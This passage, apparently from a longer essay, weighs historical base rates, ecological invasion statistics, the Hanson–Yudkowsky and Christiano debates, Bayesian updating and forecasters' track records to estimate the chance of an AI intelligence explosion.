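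Feedback is the most informative feature. In farming and British industry, growth produced more of most of the inputs it needed. AlphaGo Zero generated its own training games, so the supply of human examples did not limit it, though DeepMind still had to supply the chips. In the other cases, growth did not produce more of at least one scarce input. Song farmers could feed more people but could not make more good land, and better chips did not produce more chip designers. Growth then slowed, or continued only because somebody kept supplying the missing input.

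This pattern rests on two strong cases, farming and Britain, and one from a board game. Fission does not fit it well, because nuclear reactions multiplied neutrons but did not produce physicists or purify uranium. Even a much larger sample might not settle the question. Hausmann and colleagues studied more than 80 growth accelerations and found that the vast majority were unrelated to the standard explanations.

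The evidence for the measured threshold comes only from fission. Grace lists the threshold as one of four unusual features of nuclear weapons. The others are a new physical phenomenon, massive investment, and the fact that by the time people discovered a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. With one case, nobody can tell which of the four mattered most. A commenter on Korzekwa's essay argues that people give the chain reaction too much credit for how suddenly nuclear weapons arrived, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the technical problem.

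A surprising scientific discovery is a poor warning sign by itself. Grace guessed, after glancing at a list of discoveries, that the twentieth century had about 70 as important as high-temperature superconductivity. Only two of these (about 3%), high-temperature superconductivity and nuclear fission, clearly led to one of the ten largest jumps she identified.

### Biological invasions as a check

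Ecologists have a similar forecasting problem and far more cases. When people carry a species to a new region, it may die out, survive in small numbers, or multiply until it becomes a pest. In the 1990s, Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter summarised the odds as the "tens rule". About 10% of imported species escape or are released, about 10% of those establish a lasting population, and about 10% of established species become pests. So about one imported species in a thousand becomes a pest. Williamson allowed each step to range from 5% to 20%, which gives a range of 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 125 overall.

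Global totals seem to support the last step. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, counts more than 37,000 established alien species, of which more than 3,500, or just under 10%, have documented harmful effects. But the share varies between groups. It is about 6% for plants, the largest group, 11% for microbes, 14% for vertebrates and 22% for invertebrates, according to The Earth & I's *International report on invasive species sees major global threat*.

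Most direct tests have not supported the rule. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, collected 74 tests and counted a test as supporting the rule if the measured rate was between 5% and 20%. Only 28% of the tests supported it, and support was weakest for vertebrates.

Some groups of species succeed far more often than one time in ten. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) analysed introductions worldwide, and *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) followed animals moved between those two continents. For plants, *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive species.

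| Group | Share of introduced species that established | Share of established species that became invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% |
| Mammals, worldwide (Jeschke) | 79% | 63% |
| Birds, worldwide (Jeschke) | 50% | 34% |
| Vertebrates, Europe and North America (Jeschke and Strayer) | about 50% | about 50% |
| Plants, average country (Pfadenhauer and Bradley) | – | 17% |
| Plants, average continent (Pfadenhauer and Bradley) | – | 25% |

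Multiplying the rates for the two steps suggests that about half of introduced mammals become invasive, compared with 1% under the tens rule. Some studies call a species invasive if it spreads and others only if it does harm, but this difference is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap.

The original estimate came from small groups of plants in Britain and Australia. Jeschke and colleagues also found that support for six leading hypotheses about invasions, including the tens rule, declined as more studies appeared. One explanation they discuss is that researchers first look for a pattern in the organisms where they expect to find it. A base rate from eleven periods that were chosen by judgement could be wrong for the same reason.

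The plant figures also depend on the size of the area, just as the historical rates depend on the unit counted. A continent contains many places where a species might become a pest, so its rate is higher than a single country's. Similarly, the human species as a whole had one chance to develop farming in the Holocene and did, but most regions did not develop it within the first thousand years.

The share of cases that succeed also depends on how much time has passed. *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) reports that of 7,866 ornamental plants grown in Hawaii, only 5.3% had established themselves in the wild. The share was 31% among those that arrived more than 80 years earlier, but about 2% among more recent arrivals. In Australia, 2,739 of 26,242 alien plant species are invasive, or about 10%, but *Quantifying levels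 of biological invasion* reports a prediction that another 5,907 will become weeds, which would raise the share to 33%. Some of the historical cases counted as failures may also succeed later. Treating fusion as undecided, for example, would raise the loose estimate from 38% to 42%.

Deliberate effort seems to improve the odds. Williamson and Fitter made an exception for insects and other organisms that people release to control weeds. According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, 61% of these established themselves and 32% controlled the weed, partly because people released them in large numbers. People also choose these organisms for the job, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of effort.

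Unrecorded failures remain a problem even here. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out that people usually don't know about introductions that failed. Some of the high rates for mammals and birds may therefore reflect poor records of animals that died out. Jeschke also had no worldwide data on how many animals people released.

Ecologists have responded partly by replacing the single rate with separate ones. Jeschke and Petr Pyšek later proposed 25% for plants and invertebrates, according to *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*. Other ecologists study how a species interacts with its new surroundings, for instance whether leaving its natural enemies behind helps it spread. In the 2012 review, 54% of tests supported that idea, about twice the share that supported the tens rule.

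## Weighing base rates against arguments about how AI works

Explosive change followed about a third of the favourable periods under the loose rule, and a reasonable estimate under the strict rule is between a tenth and a fifth. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can accept both figures and still argue that AI works differently from farming, steam engines or computer chips. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much an argument about AI's mechanism should change a historical estimate.

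### How to forecast something new

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate on this question of method. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-written AI program would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%. They agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. Hanson thought they disagreed because they relied on different concepts.

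His own concepts came from growth economics. He called them abstractions, because each one ignores most details of a thing and keeps those that matter for one purpose. We need a hammer's length and the weight of its head to calculate how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. AI could differ from farming and industry in almost every detail and still resemble them in what determines growth. Thousands of economists had tested the growth concepts over decades, while hardly anyone besides Yudkowsky had used his.

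Yudkowsky thought the right forecasting method depends on the problem. Engineers can plot a moon rocket's path before anyone has launched one because they can predict each part precisely. When people have attempted many similar projects, the results of those projects are a better guide than the latest plan, because planners are too optimistic. But when the underlying causes change, he expected both methods to fail and allowed only a "weak inside view", in which a forecaster thinks through the causes and draws loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favours one side.

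Moore's law was his main example. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. He expected progress to speed up if minds that think a million times as fast took over the engineering, but he would not say by how much. Hanson also allowed that his own trend might fail, and put the chance that the next growth mode would not follow the earlier pattern at between a quarter and a half.

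Yudkowsky's argument is convincing about the direction of change, but the dispute is mostly about how large the change would be. A doubling in the speed of progress would fit his argument but fall far short of the loose rule's fivefold rise. He could not think of a historical case in which a trend had clashed with a weak inside view. Fission comes close, but Fermi's group had measured k by 1942, so the group's forecast was more like the one for the moon rocket.

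Christiano relies more on trends and expects them to bend gradually. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of any system is easier to build, so somebody will build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the economy, so growth would be very fast before the full version arrived. He therefore expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

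Christiano's forecast is hard to combine with a belief that transformative AI is very close. If world output doubles during 2032, then on his view it must already have doubled between the start of 2028 and the start of 2032. That requires growth of about 19% a year from 2028, compared with about 3.5% a year in the late twentieth century. Someone who expects a one-year doubling that soon has to expect either an extraordinary boom almost immediately or a fast takeoff.

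A trend can also end when whatever sustained it disappears. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict, in 1909, that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mostly about how technology develops over long periods, not about technical facts. They think the claim that a transformation is inevitable needs a great deal of support. That is right, but the claim that an explosion has a 20% chance needs much less.

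### What people mean by the "outside view"

Forecasters often call Hanson's approach the outside view and Yudkowsky's the inside view. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, recommended that people stop using both terms. The outside view originally meant reference class forecasting, in which a forecaster estimates how likely an event is from how often similar events have happened in similar situations. Kokotajlo found that people had come to use the term for at least six other things:

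- extrapolating a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- adjusting an estimate for a suspected bias
- deferring to a large group, such as a market or a survey of experts
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- starting from a low probability that comes only from intuition

The term "inside view" had become just as broad, and he put one well-known model of when transformative AI will arrive on both of his lists. He guessed that only about 20% of people who said "outside view" were using a reference class.

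Kokotajlo objected that people use the good record of reference classes in forecasting research to justify other methods that lack such a record, though he was not against any of the methods themselves. Someone who says an explosion is unlikely "on the outside view" may have counted past cases or may just find the idea outlandish. If they name the method, others can judge how much weight to give it.

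Some readers thought he went too far. One pointed out that people also misuse the word "truth", and that this is no reason to give it up. Another kept using both terms because some methods rely on patterns and others on causal reasoning. That difference is real, but a forecaster can't use it to determine how much weight a particular argument deserves.

Kokotajlo also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, the eleven favourable periods are closer to analogies than to a reference class. Their base rate of about a third is still useful, but it is less reliable than a rate from hundreds of closely matched cases.

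### Two reference classes for AI

AI can be compared with more than one class of past events. It is software that runs on computer chips, so earlier computing and AI projects are one natural class. If it can eventually do most human work, it may also change production as much as farming or industry did, which makes those transitions a second class. The next table applies Laplace's formula to both classes under the loose rule.

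| Reference class | Periods | Explosions | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and AI, judged by general AI ability | 5 | 0 | 14% | 1–39% |
| Whole economies: farming, Song China, the Dutch Republic and Britain | 4 | 2 | 50% | 19–81% |

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Both counts are correct, but one estimate is more than three times the other. Both classes are so small that the intervals overlap, and the data cannot show that the true rates differ.

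Choosing between the reference classes requires some view of what causes explosive growth. Yudkowsky argued against Hanson that anyone who groups AI with farming and industry has already assumed that similar causes are at work. A forecaster who prefers the computing class also assumes something about causes, that AI will keep depending on human researchers as earlier software did.

It is safer to start from a broad class and adjust for specific evidence than to start from a narrow one, even though the members of a narrow class are more alike. For example, growth supplied most of the scarce inputs in farming, industrial Britain and AlphaGo Zero. All three were explosive, which gives an estimate of 80%. But this shared feature stood out only after the outcomes were known, and a forecaster who can choose a class that way can reach almost any estimate.

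Years of AI research are another possible reference class. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one. If each year had carried the same unknown chance of an explosion, Laplace's rule of succession would give a 14% chance of one in the next ten years. But Good and Bostrom expected an explosion only once machines could do the work of AI researchers, so the years before that point are weak evidence against their theory.

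El Louadi also argues that returns are diminishing. Yearly gains on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. His paper also predates METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up, mostly because of AI's help with research.

### AI Impacts' review of the arguments for a jump

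AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examines eleven reasons to expect a sudden jump around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It finds none of them compelling but leaves the question open. The review starts from the rarity of large jumps in technology, citing about five verified cases. The group's later investigation found more, but the chance of a jump at any particular time is still low. At the later estimate of 0.1% per trend per year, a given measure has about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump in the ten years around human-level AI.

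One of the eleven arguments is based on human evolution. Humans separated from other apes recently in evolutionary terms, yet have been vastly more successful in some ways. If a small change in the brain caused that, a small change in an AI system might make a similarly large difference.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for skill at science or engineering. Early humans may not have been far ahead of their relatives in that kind of success. If evolution had selected for the things humans now excel at, it would probably have first produced animals with chimp-sized brains that were fairly bad at them. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets them share discoveries, rather than to far better individual brains.

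The reply is persuasive if AI developers select directly for useful abilities, because they should then build many mediocre systems before an excellent one. Language models have developed this way so far. Companies sold versions that could do part of a programmer's job long before they had any that could do most of it. AI Impacts would take the evolutionary argument more seriously if individual humans turned out to be far better than apes at something evolution had been selecting for.

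The intelligence explosion argument is more relevant to the historical cases. AI Impacts notes that each step of such an explosion would be only a little faster than the last, so it would not strictly be a jump. It could still look like one to people living through it.

AI Impacts replies that positive feedback is common but rarely becomes fast and persistent enough to dominate, so anyone who predicts an explosion has to show why the AI feedback loop would be exceptional. It said it would reconsider if quantitative models of the current relationships pointed to very fast growth. Economists have since built such models, and the central estimate puts the loop at about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. This makes the reply weaker than in 2018, because the loop is no longer merely hypothetical and might be close to the threshold.

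Another argument is that a company could copy the first human-level AI onto a huge number of computers. AI Impacts answers that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying can make an existing jump bigger but does not create one. This answer assumes, as Christiano's argument does, that a slightly worse AI will already be in wide use.

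A small technical gain could also become enormously valuable if it crosses a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because explosive power per kilogram jumped while cost-effectiveness did not clearly do so. AI Impacts describes the argument as theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

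### Updating a base rate without counting evidence twice

Some forecasters make one estimate from history and another from their own model, then average the two with weights chosen by intuition. Kokotajlo objects that forecasting researchers do not recommend this. Averaging also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If a model predicts an explosion because effort is rising, and the base rate comes from periods of rising effort, both estimates already account for the rising effort.

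Bayes' rule makes the problem easier to see. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if an explosion follows / chance of the evidence if none follows

If the base rate is 10%, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Evidence that is three times as likely before an explosion as otherwise raises the odds to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. We can check this by imagining 100 favourable periods, 10 of which lead to an explosion. If a feature is present in 60% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90, it appears in 6 + 18 = 24 periods, of which 6, or 25%, lead to an explosion.

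Rising effort and falling difficulty cannot raise the estimate above the base rate, because a period had to have both to count as favourable. They are equally common before explosions and before disappointments, so their likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who multiplied the odds by 3 for rising effort and again by 3 for falling difficulty would raise the estimate from 10% to 50% without any new evidence.

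Bostrom's two conditions are a reason to compare AI with other favourable periods instead of with all of history. The base rate already reflects that comparison, which is the main problem with using the conditions to argue that AI will be an exception. Only evidence that distinguishes the favourable periods that were explosive from those that weren't should move the estimate further.

An unusually large rise in effort might be evidence beyond the base rate, which includes only the fact that effort rose. Effort in AI research has grown faster than effort did in most of the historical cases. But the AI industry of the 1980s grew from a few million dollars to billions in eight years and then collapsed, while effort in early farming probably rose over thousands of years. In this small sample, faster growth in effort does not distinguish the cases where explosive change followed from those where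 it didn't.

The next table shows the updated probability for several base rates and likelihood ratios.

| Base rate | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 14% | 21% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% | 43% | 56% | 71% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 56% | 68% | 81% |

The choice of reference class matters about as much as the new evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the answer ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the base rate. Evidence can also lower the estimate. A likelihood ratio of one half would reduce an estimate of 10% to about 5%.

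### What would justify each ratio

These ratios are illustrative, because nobody has enough cases to measure them. We can still say roughly what kind of evidence would support each one.

Anything equally common before successes and failures should get a likelihood ratio of 1. That includes confident predictions by leading researchers, which came before both of the earlier AI booms.

METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 might warrant a likelihood ratio of 2. Progress would probably speed up before an explosion, but it would also speed up in a growth spurt that later ended.

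A likelihood ratio of 3 might suit strong evidence that AI's feedback reaches most of its scarce inputs. Three of the four explosive periods had this kind of feedback, and none of the seven other periods did. Laplace's formula turns these counts into 67% and 11%, a ratio of 6. That is too high for AI, because this feedback was identified as important with hindsight and AI has only part of it. AI now does some AI research and earns money that pays for chips, but people still build the chips and supply much of the judgement.

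A ratio of 5 would require a measurement indicating that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. One company's data might be enough, although measurement errors could make a weak loop look strong. A ratio of 10 would be reasonable if outsiders got the same result at several companies using different measures.

A direct test could justify a far higher likelihood ratio. If AI progress kept accelerating while the number of people and chips stayed fixed, the history of other technologies would hardly matter. Fission is an example of such a large update. In early 1939, Fermi gave a chain reaction a 10% chance. Of the later estimates, 99% would have been fair once the neutron multiplication factor k had passed 1, and moving from 10% to 99% requires a ratio of almost 900.

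Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given the outcome. Anthropic's share of code written by AI, its automation index and METR's study all concern the same company and partly reflect the same change. Giving each a ratio of 2 would raise a 10% probability to 47%, while treating all three as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2 would raise it only to 18%.

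For AI in late 2026, a combined ratio between 1 and 3 seems reasonable. The feedback is stronger than in earlier computing, and there are signs that it has begun to speed up research. But the best estimate is that the loop is still below the threshold, and most of the evidence comes from AI companies.

### How forecasters have done on AI

Research on superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, recommends starting from base rates. If careful forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that might be a reason to distrust low base rates. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether they have, with both superforecasters and AI experts.

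The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

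They made a similar error more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

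This example is weaker than it looks because the score came from very few problems. According to a comment under the report, the set had only 15, so 33% means 5 correct answers. The previous four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 did much better than any one of them, but it solved only two more problems than they had between them.

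The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The highest value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

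Extrapolating the trend would have given a higher forecast. The forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months, whereas METR's 50% series had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach almost 6 hours by the end of the year. On this question, relying on trends, as Christiano prefers, would have worked better than the panel's judgement.

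Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. The experts now give a 24% chance that its impact will be comparable to that of farming, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to that of the rise of humans. These forecasts cover the size of AI's effects but not how suddenly they arrive.

None of this is a clean test of base rates, because panel members could use any method. Superforecasters did about as well as experts overall, so a lack of technical knowledge alone doesn't explain the underestimates. Researchers have also overestimated progress, as Simon and Newell did in the 1950s when they expected a computer chess champion within ten years.

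### Why errors about benchmarks are limited evidence

An explosion requires a large change in the growth rate, but a forecaster can keep underestimating benchmark scores even if that rate never changes. Suppose time horizons always double every four months, but forecasters always assume seven. After a year the true value will be 2.4 times their forecast, and after two years 6 times.

Benchmarks also measure a model's abilities, not how much those abilities speed up research. A model could get a full score on a programming test several years earlier than expected while its developers still had to wait for training runs.

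Forecasters would tend to underestimate AI progress if an explosion were coming, but they also underestimated it between 2022 and 2025, when no explosion occurred. The likelihood ratio for these errors is therefore probably only a little above 1. The errors are better evidence about timing, because if AI reaches a given ability sooner than forecasters expect, any explosion that depends on that ability could also come sooner.

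Asking forecasters about acceleration itself would be more useful. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions, and how this would affect society. The sample was small, and the participants' accuracy on such questions is still unknown.

Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to questions about AI takeoff. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI forecasters have probably caught up with skilled humans on a standard benchmark, a year after he wrote that they could not compete. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Whether AI research will accelerate once AI can do most of it is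 a conditional question, and forecasters have no resolved cases to show how well they answer it.
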